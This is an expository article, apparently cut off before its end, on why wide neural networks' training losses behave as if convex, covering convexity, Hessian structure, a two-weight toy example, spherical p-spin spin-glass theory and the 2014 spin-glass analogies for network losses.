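# Why wide neural networks have loss landscapes that look convex, and the spin-glass analogies that came before

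## Loss functions, convexity and over-parameterisation

The loss landscape of a neural network is its training loss viewed as a function of all the network's weights. Training moves the weights downhill on this landscape. For most functions of many variables, this is an unreliable way to find the lowest point, because it can end in a local minimum well above it. Large networks rarely have this trouble, and many of them fit every example in their training set. Since about 2014, researchers have offered two main explanations. The older one compares the loss to the energy of a spin glass, a disordered magnet that physicists had studied for decades. The newer one dates from 2018 and holds that a very wide network trains much as if its landscape were a single bowl. Both explanations concern how well a network fits its training data, not how well it does on new data.

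### Networks and gradient descent

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers in it, the weights. With one hidden layer and one output it has the form

f(x) = c₁φ(u₁·x + h₁) + … + cₘφ(uₘ·x + hₘ).

The input x is a list of d numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each of the m terms is a neuron, which takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds an offset, applies a fixed non-linear function φ (the activation) and multiplies the result by an output weight. A common activation is the ReLU, φ(z) = max(z, 0). The number of neurons m is the width of the layer. Each neuron has d + 2 weights, counting the offset, so the network has m(d + 2). Deeper networks feed the outputs of one layer of neurons into the next, and each hidden layer has its own width.

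Write w for the list of all the weights, and suppose there are n training examples, each an input xᵢ with a target yᵢ. The loss measures how badly the network fits them. The standard choice for predicting numbers is the squared error,

L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ)²,

and the difference rᵢ = f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ is the residual on example i. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy instead, which penalises the network for giving the correct label a low probability.

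Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeats the step w ← w − η∇L(w). The gradient ∇L points in the direction of steepest increase, so the step goes the other way, and the step size η sets how far. In practice the gradient usually comes from a small random batch of examples, which makes each step noisy, and the method is then called stochastic gradient descent. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) stress in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can write down the architecture, data, objective and update rule exactly and can record every weight during training. Training is still hard to understand because these simple ingredients interact in complex ways.

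### What convexity would guarantee

A function is convex if its graph lies on or below every straight chord between two of its points. For a loss this means that

L((1 − t)w + tw′) ≤ (1 − t)L(w) + tL(w′)

for any two settings of the weights w and w′ and any t between 0 and 1. A bowl is convex and an egg carton is not.

Every local minimum of a convex function L is a global minimum, so a downhill walk cannot get stuck at a higher one. To prove this, suppose w is a local minimum, so that no nearby point has lower loss. For any other point w′, the point a small enough fraction t of the way from w to w′ is still near w, so its loss is at least L(w). By convexity, its loss is also at most (1 − t)L(w) + tL(w′). Therefore L(w) ≤ L(w′), and w is a global minimum. Bubeck (2014), in *Convex Optimization*, calls this a "local to global phenomenon", because information about a point's immediate neighbourhood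 is enough to show that the point is a global minimum. Similarly, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) proves that any point where a differentiable convex function has zero gradient is a global minimum.

Convexity also guarantees a rate of convergence for gradient descent. Suppose a convex loss has a minimum at w* and its gradient never changes by more than β times the distance moved. Bubeck shows that the t-th iterate of gradient descent, started at w₁ with step size 1/β, has a loss within 2β‖w₁ − w*‖²/(t − 1) of the minimum. The number of weights does not appear in this bound, although β and the starting distance may grow with it.

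A convex function can have many minima or none. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the examples max(|x| − 1, 0), which is zero on a whole interval, and exp(x), which approaches zero as x decreases but never reaches it. If a convex function has two minima, the chord between them is flat, so every point on the line segment joining them is also a minimum. A function whose minima form a curved set is therefore not convex.

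### Critical points and their index

Without convexity, a point where the gradient is zero, called a critical point, may not be a global minimum. The next step is to examine the Hessian, ∇²L, the matrix of second derivatives. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along perpendicular directions, positive where the landscape bends up and negative where it bends down. A twice-differentiable function is convex exactly when its Hessian has no negative eigenvalue anywhere.

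A critical point's index counts how many of the Hessian's eigenvalues are negative there. At a local minimum it is zero. An index of zero guarantees a local minimum only if the point is non-degenerate, meaning that no eigenvalue is zero. For example, x³ has a critical point of index zero at x = 0 that is not a minimum. A saddle is a critical point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum. Typically, the landscape rises from a saddle in some directions and falls in others.

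A spurious local minimum is a local minimum whose loss is above the global minimum. It can lie in a flat region rather than at the bottom of a pit. Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, consider a single neuron with a single training example. With a ReLU and both input and target equal to 1, the loss is (1 − v·max(u, 0))², where u and v are the two weights. Whenever u is negative, the output is 0 and the loss is 1, and small enough changes to the weights do not affect the loss. Every such point is a spurious local minimum, and gradient descent started there never moves.

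### Two meanings of over-parameterised

The literature uses "over-parameterised" in two ways. In the first, the network has more weights than training constraints, with one constraint for each output that has to match a target on each example. A network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and one output has 1,200 weights, so it is over-parameterised on 500 training examples, which give 500 constraints. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) uses a looser definition, in which the weights far outnumber the training samples.

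"Over-parameterised" has another meaning in teacher–student models, where a fixed "teacher" network generates the targets and a "student" network of the same form learns to reproduce them. The student is over-parameterised if it has more neurons than the target needs, which usually means more than the teacher has. A six-neuron student learning from a five-neuron teacher is over-parameterised in this sense, but not in the first sense if it is trained on a million examples, which would impose far more constraints than it has weights.

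### Where the non-convexity comes from

The usual losses are convex functions of the network's outputs f. Squared error is quadratic in f, and cross-entropy is convex in the raw scores that a classifier produces. If the outputs were linear in the weights, the loss would be convex in the weights too, and training would amount to linear or logistic regression. But the outputs are not linear in the weights, both because the activation is nonlinear and because the weights of different layers are multiplied together.

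Cohen and Razin (2024), in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*, isolate this second cause by removing the activation. Their network multiplies the input by two or more weight matrices in turn. When every matrix is zero, the gradient is also zero, because the derivative of the loss with respect to any one matrix contains the others as factors. If the loss were convex in the weights, this point would have to be a global minimum. It is one only if the best linear fit to the data always outputs zero. Otherwise the loss is non-convex, even though the network can compute only linear functions of its input.

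The Hessian shows how much non-convexity there is and where. Write fᵢ for f(xᵢ; w) and apply the chain rule to the squared error once:

∇L = Σᵢ rᵢ ∇fᵢ.

Each term is a product of two things that depend on w, so differentiating again gives two sums:

∇²L = Σᵢ ∇fᵢ ∇fᵢᵀ + Σᵢ rᵢ ∇²fᵢ.

The first sum, the Gauss–Newton matrix, uses only first derivatives of the network. Its curvature in any direction v is Σᵢ (∇fᵢ·v)², a sum of squares, so the matrix is positive semi-definite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. The second sum multiplies the network's own curvature on each example by that example's residual, and it can have either sign. All negative curvature in the landscape comes from this second sum, which vanishes if the network is linear in its weights or if the residuals are all zero.

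For other losses, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the output goes into the middle of the first term, and the first derivative replaces the residual in the second term (*A New Perspective on Shampoo's Preconditioner*, 2024). The first term stays positive semi-definite for any loss that is convex in the outputs, as *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) shows in a proposition.

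The size of the second part in a real network has to be measured. *A New Perspective on Shampoo's Preconditioner* cites earlier measurements in which the Gauss–Newton part closely tracked the full Hessian during training. This is encouraging, but a good overall match leaves room for small negative eigenvalues, and a single one is enough to break convexity. In *Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit*, Riedl, Spiliopoulos and Sirignano (2026) study a network with one hidden layer and squared error, and bound the second part, which they call the "non-convex contribution". They train the network with a regularised Newton method, which adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to the Hessian. At large enough width, the sum has only positive eigenvalues throughout training. The required multiple can shrink to zero as the width grows, but at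 any finite width the Hessian alone may still have negative eigenvalues.

### The smallest example

Take a network with one input, one hidden neuron, no activation and no offsets. Its two weights are a and b, and on the input 1 it outputs their product ab. Give it that one training example with target 1. The loss is

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)².

The points (2, ½) and (½, 2) both have zero loss. Their midpoint is (1.25, 1.25), where ab = 1.5625 and the loss is ½ × 0.5625², about 0.158. A convex function could not rise between two of its minima, so L is not convex.

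In the sketch, the horizontal axis is a and the vertical axis is b. Stars mark the minima, P and Q are the two points just named, M is their midpoint, and S is the saddle at the origin.

```
                b
                |   P
                |    *
                |    *
                |     *   M
                |       *
                |          *
                |             * Q
                |
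----------------S---------------- a
                |
* *             |
     *          |
        *       |
          *     |
           *    |
           *    |
            *   |
```

The gradient is ((ab − 1)b, (ab − 1)a). It vanishes on the curve ab = 1 and at the origin, and nowhere else. The minima form a curve because there are two weights and only one constraint, so this tiny network is over-parameterised in the sense of weights against constraints. The Hessian has diagonal entries b² and a², and both off-diagonal entries are 2ab − 1. Its values at a few points show the different kinds of place on the landscape:

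| Point (a, b) | Loss | Hessian eigenvalues | Kind of point |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | −1 and 1 | saddle of index 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 and 2 | global minimum |
| (2, ½) | 0 | 0 and 4.25 | global minimum |
| (1.25, 1.25) | 0.158 | −0.56 and 3.69 | not critical |

At the midpoint, the negative curvature lies exactly along the line from P to Q. The Gauss–Newton part contributes nothing in that direction, because a small step along the line raises one weight as much as it lowers the other and leaves the product ab unchanged to first order. The curvature of the loss along the line is therefore the residual, 0.5625, times the curvature of ab, which is −1. The Hessian has a negative eigenvalue even arbitrarily close to the minima, on the outer side of the curve, because its determinant, (1 − ab)(3ab − 1), is negative whenever ab exceeds 1.

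Along the curve, one eigenvalue is zero and the other is a² + b². This is a special case of a formula that Gan (2026) gives in *Product-Stability* for any loss of the form l(xy). The valley floor is therefore level, but its walls get steeper without limit as one weight grows and the other shrinks. Gradient descent with step size η can normally settle only where the largest eigenvalue is below 2/η. With a step size of 0.5 the limit is 4, so the minimum at (1, 1), where the eigenvalue is 2, is stable, while the one at (2, ½), where it is 4.25, is not.

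The landscape is nevertheless easy to optimise. It has no spurious local minima, and with very small steps gradient descent fails only from starting points on the line a = −b, which lead to the saddle. From anywhere else it reaches the curve of minima. The starting point determines where on the curve it ends, because a² − b² stays constant during descent (a special case of a conservation law that Cohen and Razin prove for linear networks of any depth). For example, descent from (1, 0) ends near (1.27, 0.79).

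Adding a third weight makes the saddle at the origin degenerate. For ½(abc − 1)², the whole Hessian vanishes there, so the index is zero, even though the loss falls if all three weights increase together. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, warn that such saddles can make it harder for gradient descent to escape in deep linear networks.

### The puzzle

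Nobody can list the critical points of a network with millions of weights. Classical results for non-convex functions guarantee only that gradient descent approaches a critical point, which may be a saddle or a poor minimum. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) adds that even simple-looking non-convex problems are NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently. *Piecewise convexity of artificial neural networks* (2016) constructs a very simple non-linear network with bad strict local minima, and points out that training a certain kind of network is NP-complete. Sun and colleagues quote an earlier warning from Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who complained in the expanded edition of *Perceptrons* that other researchers took the danger of getting trapped too lightly, and conjectured that it would get worse as the number of inputs grew.

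In practice, however, wide networks turned out to be easier to train than narrow ones. The noise in stochastic gradient descent may help, since it can push the weights off a saddle point or out of a shallow local minimum, but it is unlikely to be the main reason. *Generalized Convexity and Smoothness via Conjugate Duality* (2026) cites experiments in which networks still fit standard benchmarks with batches of 5,000 to 6,000 examples, where the noise is much weaker. It also cites experiments in which networks with more weights than constraints reached zero error using nearly the full training set at every step.

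In the explanation based on an analogy with spin glasses, the loss landscape is rough, but nearly all of its minima are almost as good as the best one. In the other explanation, width makes the problem effectively convex, either because the weights move so little that the network is close to linear in them, or because the loss is convex in the distribution of neurons, though not in the weights. Huang and Deng describe the assumptions behind the spin-glass argument as unverified for practical architectures, and the width arguments are cleanest for networks wider than any that exist.

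## Spin-glass landscapes and their critical points

A spin glass is a magnetic material whose atoms interact in a disordered way. Each atom has a spin, which acts like a tiny bar magnet. In iron, neighbouring spins have lower energy when they point the same way, so they tend to align. In a spin glass, some pairs favour the same direction and others favour opposite directions, with no regular pattern. Subag (2026) recounts in *Geometry of spherical spin glasses* that experimenters noticed the odd behaviour of spin-glass alloys in the early 1970s, and that the name comes from the disordered positions of atoms in ordinary glass. In 1975 Edwards and Anderson modelled the alloys with random couplings between neighbouring spins. That year Sherrington and Kirkpatrick proposed a simpler model in which every spin interacts with every other.

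Random couplings between spins generally can't all be satisfied at once. Suppose three spins can each point up or down, and each pair has lower energy when its spins point in opposite directions. At least one pair must point the same way. With thousands of spins there are a huge number of compromises, and many are local minima of the energy. Physicists call a landscape glassy when the number of local minima grows exponentially with the number of variables and the barriers between deep minima grow as well. If such a system cools quickly, its energy falls more and more slowly and stays above the lowest possible value.

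### The spherical p-spin model

The standard solvable example replaces the up-or-down spins with N real numbers σ₁, …, σ_N. Its energy is a random polynomial of degree p in these numbers. For p = 3 it is

H(σ) = (1/N) Σ Jᵢⱼₖ σᵢσⱼσₖ,

where the sum runs over all i, j and k from 1 to N, and the couplings Jᵢⱼₖ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For general p, each term multiplies p of the numbers, and the factor in front is N^(−(p−1)/2). The numbers must also satisfy σ₁² + … + σ_N² = N, which confines them to a sphere of radius √N. Without this constraint there would be no lowest energy, since scaling up any point with negative energy would lower it without limit.

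In N = 1,000 dimensions, the p = 3 model has a billion couplings. The energy H at any given point has mean zero and variance N, so at a random starting point it is around 30 in magnitude, while the minimum is about −1,657. The energy per dimension, u = H/N, is easier to work with. It is close to 0 at a random start and about −1.657 at the minimum.

The case p = 2 is not glassy. The energy is a quadratic form, σ·Mσ for a random symmetric matrix M, and its 2N critical points on the sphere are the eigenvectors of M, taken with both signs. The only local minima are the two opposite eigenvectors with the lowest eigenvalue, and both are global minima. For p ≥ 3, the number of critical points is exponential in N.

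### Counting critical points

The number of critical points depends on the random couplings, and the Kac–Rice formula gives its mean. Take first a random smooth function f of one variable, whose critical points are the zeros of f′. Where f′ crosses zero, it stays between −ε and ε over an interval of length about 2ε/|f″|. Giving each point of that interval a weight of |f″|/(2ε) makes every crossing contribute 1 to the total. Adding up the weights therefore counts the crossings. As ε shrinks to zero, the average over the randomness becomes

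mean number = ∫ E[ |f″(x)| given f′(x) = 0 ] × (probability density of f′(x) at 0) dx.

In many dimensions the absolute value of the Hessian's determinant takes the place of |f″|. The determinant of a large random matrix is usually hard to handle, but in the p-spin model every point of the sphere is statistically alike, so a calculation at one point is enough. Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý (2010), in *Random Matrices and complexity of Spin Glasses*, also show that the Hessian has a simple distribution once the energy is known. At a point with energy u per dimension, it is a symmetric matrix of independent Gaussian entries minus pu times the identity matrix. (The Hessian here measures curvature along the sphere.)

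The eigenvalues of a large matrix of this kind follow a semicircular distribution. For the Hessian it is centred at −pu and extends 2√(p(p−1)) to either side. At u = 0 half of the eigenvalues are negative. Lower energies shift the whole semicircle to the right, and its left edge reaches zero when u = −E∞, where

E∞ = 2√((p−1)/p).

The threshold energy is −E∞, where E∞ is about 1.633 for p = 3. At a typical critical point above this threshold, a fixed fraction of the Hessian's eigenvalues is negative, so the index is proportional to N. Below it, the bulk of the spectrum is positive.

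To get the counts themselves, Auffinger and colleagues turn the determinant into an average over a slightly larger random matrix. Let λₖ be the (k+1)-th smallest eigenvalue of an N × N random symmetric matrix, scaled so that its eigenvalues fill the interval from −√2 to √2. Then the mean number of critical points of index k is exactly

2√(2/p) · (p−1)^(N/2) · E[ exp(−N(p−2)λₖ²/(2p)) ].

The exponential growth rates follow from this formula. For any fixed k, the eigenvalue λₖ sits at the edge of the spectrum, near −√2, so λₖ² is close to 2 and the mean grows like e^(Nr) with

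r = ½ ln(p−1) − (p−2)/p.

This rate is the same for minima (k = 0) as for saddles of any fixed index. Eigenvalues near zero dominate the total over all k because they make the last factor close to 1, so the rate for all critical points is ½ ln(p−1).

For p = 3 in 1,000 dimensions, the rate for all critical points is about 0.3466, which gives e^346.6, or about 10^150 critical points. The rate for minima is about 0.0132, which gives e^13.2, or about half a million minima. Both estimates include only the leading exponential. Auffinger and colleagues derive a sharper formula for the total, which increases it by a factor of about 100, a small correction relative to 10^150.

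*The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues, 2015) applies these results to neural networks, but its formula for the fixed-index rate has the constant (p−2)/(4(p−1)), where Auffinger and colleagues have (p−2)/p. With the printed constant, the example would have about 10^96 minima instead of half a million. The formula is probably missing a factor of u², which equals 4(p−1)/p at the threshold. It also makes the rate jump at −E∞, although the accompanying text describes the rate as continuous.

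### Ground state, threshold and layers

The number of critical points falls steeply with energy. This table gives the values for p = 3 and N = 1,000, calculated from the formulas of Auffinger and colleagues to leading exponential order:

| Energy per dimension u | Expected critical points below u | Share of negative eigenvalues at u |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^150 | 50% |
| −1 | 10^96 | 14% |
| −1.5 | 10^28 | 1.4% |
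| −1.633 (threshold) | about half a million | 0 |
| −1.645 | about a thousand | 0 |
| −1.657 (ground state) | about 1 | 0 |

Most critical points lie far above the threshold and have hundreds of downhill directions. The probability of finding even one critical point of fixed index above the threshold shrinks like e^(−cN²) for some positive constant c, much faster than the number of critical points grows. A large p-spin landscape therefore has essentially no local minima above the threshold. The minima lie in a narrow band between the ground state and the threshold, mostly near the threshold.

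Below the threshold, a critical point requires a rare random matrix, one with eigenvalues outside the usual range. For a critical point of index k at energy u, k + 1 eigenvalues of the larger matrix have to lie that far out. The growth rate for index k below u is therefore

½ ln(p−1) − (p−2)u²/(4(p−1)) − (k+1)I(u),

where I(u) is the cost of pushing out one eigenvalue. It is zero at the threshold and increases as u falls.

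For each k, this rate reaches zero at a level −Eₖ, below which the expected number of critical points of index k shrinks exponentially with N. The rate is smaller for higher indices, so it reaches zero at a higher level, and the critical points form layers. The lowest layer, from −E₀ to −E₁, contains only local minima. The next, from −E₁ to −E₂, contains minima and saddles of index 1, and the one above it also contains saddles of index 2. The levels −Eₖ approach the threshold as k increases. For p = 3, E₀ is about 1.657 and E₁ is about 1.653.

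A path from the ground state to another minimum must climb at least as high as a saddle, so it crosses a barrier of at least N(E₀ − E₁). In 1,000 dimensions this lower bound is only about 4 units of energy, but it grows in proportion to N.

For p = 3, the threshold is within 1.5% of the ground state, so any minimum in the band is nearly as good as the best one. The gap grows with p. For p = 10, the same equations give a threshold of about −1.897 and a ground state of about −2.135, which are 11% apart. As p increases further, the ground state keeps getting deeper, but the threshold never falls below −2.

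Physicists had predicted much of this picture before there were proofs. Auffinger and colleagues acknowledge that Fyodorov in 2004, and Fyodorov and Williams in 2007, had already used a variant of the method. Bray and Dean, also in 2007, studied the critical points of Gaussian random functions on high-dimensional spaces. Choromanska and colleagues cite both 2007 papers among the earlier work suggesting that critical points far above the global minimum are almost always saddles, while local minima are close to it in value.

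### How far the counts can be trusted

A few rare draws of the couplings with enormous numbers of critical points could inflate the mean. Subag describes a proof that this does not happen in the band of minima. For every p ≥ 3, and any level between the ground state and the threshold, the number of critical points below that level divided by its mean tends to 1 as N grows. The proof applies the Kac–Rice formula to pairs of critical points and shows that the mean of the squared count approaches the square of the mean. It also implies that the lowest energy converges to −E₀ for odd p, where Auffinger and colleagues had only a one-sided bound. They had already established convergence for even p ≥ 4.

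The counts were also derived for Gaussian couplings. Chen, Lu and Sen (2026), in *Universality of Annealed Complexity in the Spherical Pure p-Spin Model*, prove that the mean number of critical points below any energy level grows at the same rate if each coupling is a mixture of a Gaussian variable and another random variable with sufficiently light tails. The other variable can be uniform, or +1 or −1 with equal probability. The mixture must include some Gaussian noise. If every coupling is +1 or −1, there is a tiny chance that all are +1. The energy then depends only on the sum of the σᵢ, and every point where the sum is zero is critical, so the mean count is infinite. Chen and colleagues also cite Kim's example of a smooth, non-Gaussian distribution that matches the first 2p moments of a Gaussian but gives a higher growth rate in some range of energies. Replacing couplings with Gaussians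 of the same mean and variance can therefore change the growth rate.

Small systems do not show the layers clearly. *Spectral Gap Bounds for Langevin Dynamics in Mixed Spherical Spin Glasses* (2026) reports a direct search for critical points with p = 4 and N = 8, 10 and 12, using eight draws of the couplings for each size and 4,000 starting points per draw. The counts roughly followed the theoretical curves, but the layers were badly smeared. At N = 8, the deepest minimum had an energy of −1.87 per dimension, below the large-N ground state of about −1.79, and the search found no index-1 saddle near the lowest energy predicted for such saddles.

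### Descent after a quench

The counts describe where minima are, but not which ones gradient descent reaches. Physicists study this with a quench, in which they start the system in a random configuration and suddenly lower the temperature. The system then follows Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent in continuous time plus random noise whose strength depends on the temperature. At zero temperature the noise vanishes, leaving only gradient descent.

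The theory of the p-spin quench dates from 1993, when Cugliandolo and Kurchan solved its long-time behaviour in *Analytical Solution of the Off-Equilibrium Dynamics of a Long Range Spin-Glass Model*. They let N go to infinity before considering long times, so a barrier whose height is proportional to N becomes infinitely high, and the noise cannot carry the system over it in any finite time.

Their central quantity is the correlation C(t, t′) = (1/N) Σ σᵢ(t)σᵢ(t′), which measures how much the configuration at time t still resembles the one at an earlier time t′. Soon after t′ it settles near a plateau value q. Later it follows

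C(t, t′) = q (t′/t)^ν,

where ν is between 0 and 1. Since only the ratio of the two times matters, a system ten times as old takes ten times as long to lose the same share of its correlation. This is ageing: the longer the system has been running, the more slowly it changes. It never quite stops, however. For any fixed t′, the correlation eventually decays to zero, so the system does not settle into a single minimum.

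Cugliandolo and Kurchan also found that the dynamics approaches the threshold level, which at low temperature is an energy close to −E∞ per dimension. (Their printed threshold is smaller by a factor of √2 because they scale the couplings differently.) They call the deeper minima, which lie in well-defined valleys surrounded by barriers proportional to N, "quite irrelevant" to this dynamics.

The system slows down even without crossing barriers, because the ways to descend become fewer and flatter as its energy falls. At high energy, a large share of directions curve downwards. That share shrinks at lower energies and vanishes at the threshold, where the smallest eigenvalues are close to zero.

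Sellke (2023) proved the prediction about energy in *The Threshold Energy of Low Temperature Langevin Dynamics*. At low enough temperature, the energy under Langevin dynamics gets within any chosen distance of −E∞ in a time that does not depend on N. It then stays below −E∞ plus that distance for a time exponential in N. This holds from any starting point, even one picked with full knowledge of the couplings. The main step in the proof shows that near a saddle with a fixed fraction of downhill directions, the noise pushes the system slightly off balance and the displacement along those directions grows exponentially. The energy this releases soon exceeds the energy that the noise adds in the uphill directions.

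Sellke shows that a system whose starting point does not depend on the couplings cannot get below −E∞ in any fixed time as N grows. Sellke approximates the dynamics by an algorithm whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the couplings. Huang and Sellke had already shown that such algorithms can get below this threshold only with exponentially small probability. The stall therefore comes from the difficulty of the landscape and would affect many methods besides gradient descent. It can end over times that grow exponentially with N, because noise can then carry the system across barriers.

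Sellke's proof covers dynamics with a little noise, but not noiseless gradient descent, because the time it allows becomes infinite as the temperature goes to zero. The evidence for noiseless descent is the non-rigorous theory and simulations. Choromanska and colleagues ran stochastic gradient descent on the spin-glass energy from 1,000 random starting points in each of several dimensions between 25 and 500. In low dimensions, many runs ended at poor minima. As the dimension increased, the final energies concentrated around −E∞. *Spectral Gap Bounds for Langevin Dynamics in Mixed Spherical Spin Glasses* includes a similar test with noise, for p = 3 and N = 64. Above a temperature of 1/E∞, about 0.61, the energy after a quench agreed with its equilibrium value. Below that temperature, the energy stalled near −E∞, with a small offset that the paper attributes to the system's size and the step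 size.

### Mixed models

Only the pure model, in which every term has the same degree p, has a single threshold energy. The average curvature at a point depends on how fast the energy changes as the point moves directly away from the centre of the sphere. In the pure model, this rate is p times the energy, so the energy alone determines where the Hessian's spectrum lies. In a mixed model, which combines terms of different degrees, points with the same energy can have different spectra, and minima with nearly flat directions occur over a range of energies.

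The final energy can then depend on the route taken. *Reaching states below the threshold energy in spin glasses via quantum annealing* (2026) describes earlier results in which a plain quench of a mixed model approaches the supposed threshold, while a system that first equilibrates at an intermediate temperature reaches clearly lower energies in a time that does not grow with N. According to *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes* (2025), only the minima at the threshold lie close together with low barriers between them. Nearly flat minima above or below it are far apart and separated by high barriers, yet gradient descent can still converge to them from suitable starting points.

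Lang, Citro and colleagues (2026), in *Aging Phase Diagram and Exact Asymptotic Energies of Mixed Spherical Spin Glasses*, calculate the energy that gradient descent reaches from a random start when the energy function has terms of two different degrees. They compare it with the lowest energy that known algorithms can reach in time polynomial in N. The two are equal in pure models and in some mixtures with a strong quadratic part. If both degrees are at least 3, descent always stalls above that lowest energy. The calculation assumes a particular hierarchy of timescales, and numerical solutions of the full equations are consistent with it.

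### Spin glasses and memory networks

Physicists had applied spin glasses to neural networks well before anyone used them to describe a training loss. In Hopfield's memory networks, the neurons are the spins and the weights between them are the couplings. The weights stay fixed while the neurons change, and the network recalls a stored memory by moving to a minimum of the energy. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky analysed such networks in 1985 with the methods of spin-glass theory. Barney, Winer and Galitski (2024), in *Neural Networks as Spin Models*, apply the same correspondence to networks that classify handwritten digits and find that random initial weights produce a spin glass, which training quickly destroys. When researchers compare the training loss to a spin glass, the weights are the spins instead, and the data supply the random couplings.

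## The argument that a network's loss is a spin glass

In a large p-spin model, almost every critical point well above the ground state is a saddle. In 2014 two groups of machine-learning researchers proposed that the training loss of a large network has the same property, which would explain why gradient descent rarely ends at a poor minimum. Both groups reported measurements, and one also derived the p-spin energy from a network's loss, using several assumptions that real networks violate.

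### Saddles instead of poor minima

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued that the main obstacle in high dimensions is saddle points rather than poor local minima. They relied on Bray and Dean's result for random Gaussian functions. Nearly all critical points of such a function lie close to a curve along which the share of negative Hessian eigenvalues rises with the function's value, so minima occur only near the function's lowest values.

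Saddles can still make training look stuck. Near a saddle, gradient descent moves away along an eigenvector of the Hessian with a negative eigenvalue, at a rate proportional to the size of that eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is −0.001 and the step size is 0.1, the distance from the saddle grows by 0.01% per step, so it takes about 23,000 steps to grow tenfold.

To test the curve on real networks, Dauphin and colleagues needed a method that finds saddles, since gradient descent avoids them. Newton's method divides the gradient along each eigenvector by the eigenvalue. A negative eigenvalue reverses the step, so the method moves toward nearby saddles as readily as toward minima. They applied it to small networks on two standard image sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs). For MNIST they ran 200 searches, half from points near training runs and half from random weights.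 For CIFAR-10 they trained 100 networks for 10 to 300 passes through the data and searched from each network's final weights.

On both image sets, critical points with higher loss had a larger share of negative Hessian eigenvalues, as in the Gaussian theory. But the eigenvalues did not follow a semicircle distribution. Many were close to zero, so the loss is nearly flat in many directions around these points.

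This fits the spin-glass picture but would also fit others. In any network, the negative curvature comes from the Hessian terms that are multiplied by the training errors, so it tends to weaken as the loss falls. The searches also covered only regions near training runs and random weights, so they could have missed poor minima elsewhere.

Dauphin and colleagues found more direct evidence of saddles using a training method they designed, which divides by the absolute value of each eigenvalue so that its steps still lead downhill. They trained a network with seven hidden layers to reproduce its own input. Stochastic gradient descent stalled at a mean squared error of 1.0, which looked like a minimum, but the new method continued from there down to 0.57. The best earlier result was 0.69.

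### Where descent stops

Sagun, Güney and colleagues (2014), in *Explorations on high dimensional landscapes*, looked in neural networks for a counterpart of the spin glass's threshold energy. They first ran gradient descent on the p = 3 spin glass, 5,000 times in each dimension they tried. In high dimensions, the runs ended in a narrow band just above the threshold of −1.633 per dimension, which they call the "floor".

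For networks, Sagun and colleagues wanted a task with a known lowest loss. They trained a teacher network with hidden layers of 500 and 300 neurons on half of the MNIST training images. Student networks then learned to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for the ten digits on the other half. A student at least as large as the teacher could copy it exactly, so they took the lowest possible loss to be zero, but no student reached it. The final training loss was 0.0183 for students with two layers of 50 neurons and about 0.017 for larger ones, a level they conjectured was the floor.

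There is probably a simpler explanation. Under cross-entropy, which they used for the teacher, even a perfect copy of the teacher has a positive loss, because the teacher doesn't put all its probability on one digit. If it gave 99.76% to one digit and 0.24% to another on every image, a perfect copy would have a loss of 0.017.

When Sagun and colleagues trained on the true labels, a network of the teacher's size reached 0.00014, less than a hundredth of the supposed floor. Gradient descent on the full training set did almost as well, at 0.00016, so small-batch noise was not what kept the network out of poor minima. They also say that they are not proposing a direct equivalence between spin glasses and deep networks.

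### From a network to the p-spin energy

Choromanska and colleagues derived an equivalence between a network's loss and a spin glass, under several assumptions. They consider a ReLU network that sorts inputs into two classes, with a single output and no offsets. Let p be the number of layers of weights, which is one more than the number of hidden layers.

A ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. The network's output is therefore a sum over paths, each of which starts at one input and runs through one neuron in every hidden layer:

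Y = q Σ X · A · w⁽¹⁾w⁽²⁾…w⁽ᵖ⁾.

Here X is the input at the start of the path, and the w's are the weights along it. The factor A is 1 if every neuron on the path is active and 0 otherwise, and q is a constant. So far this is exact. A network with 100 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons has 20,100 weights and a million paths, with p = 3.

Choromanska and colleagues give every path its own input value, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. These values become the random couplings of the spin glass. In the real network, 10,000 paths start at each pixel and share its value, so the model replaces an image's 100 numbers with a million independent ones.

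They treat each A as a random variable that equals 1 with the same probability ρ on every path, independently of the inputs. Averaging over these variables replaces each A with ρ, so the output becomes a polynomial in the weights, and the ReLU affects it only through the constant ρ. In a real network, the input and the weights determine A, and paths that share a neuron all depend on whether that neuron is active.

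*The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (Baskerville, Keating and colleagues, 2021) tested one consequence of this assumption. If activations were independent coin flips, every neuron would be active on about the same share of inputs. With 10,000 inputs and a fair coin, the standard deviation of that share would be only half a percentage point. In networks trained on MNIST, however, the share varied widely from neuron to neuron. It was strongly concentrated only in a fully connected network with random weights and random inputs. The share of neurons active on a given input varied less, and in most tests only slightly. Even if every neuron had been active equally often, this would have been weak support for the assumption, because such neurons can still depend on one another.

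**Redundant weights.** The next assumption is that a much smaller set of distinct values, reused across the network, can replace the separate weights. The derivation needs Λ distinct values, where Λ is the p-th root of the number of paths. In the example, Λ is 100, so 100 values replace 20,100 weights.

Choromanska and colleagues cite work in which up to 95% of a network's weights could be predicted from the rest. In their own test, on part of MNIST, restricting each weight to three values reduced accuracy by less than 2.5%. They infer that two networks with similar accuracy classify nearly all examples alike. That does not follow, since two networks that are each right on 90% of examples can disagree on 20% of them. Even if two networks compute almost the same function at one setting of the weights, their losses can have quite different critical points.

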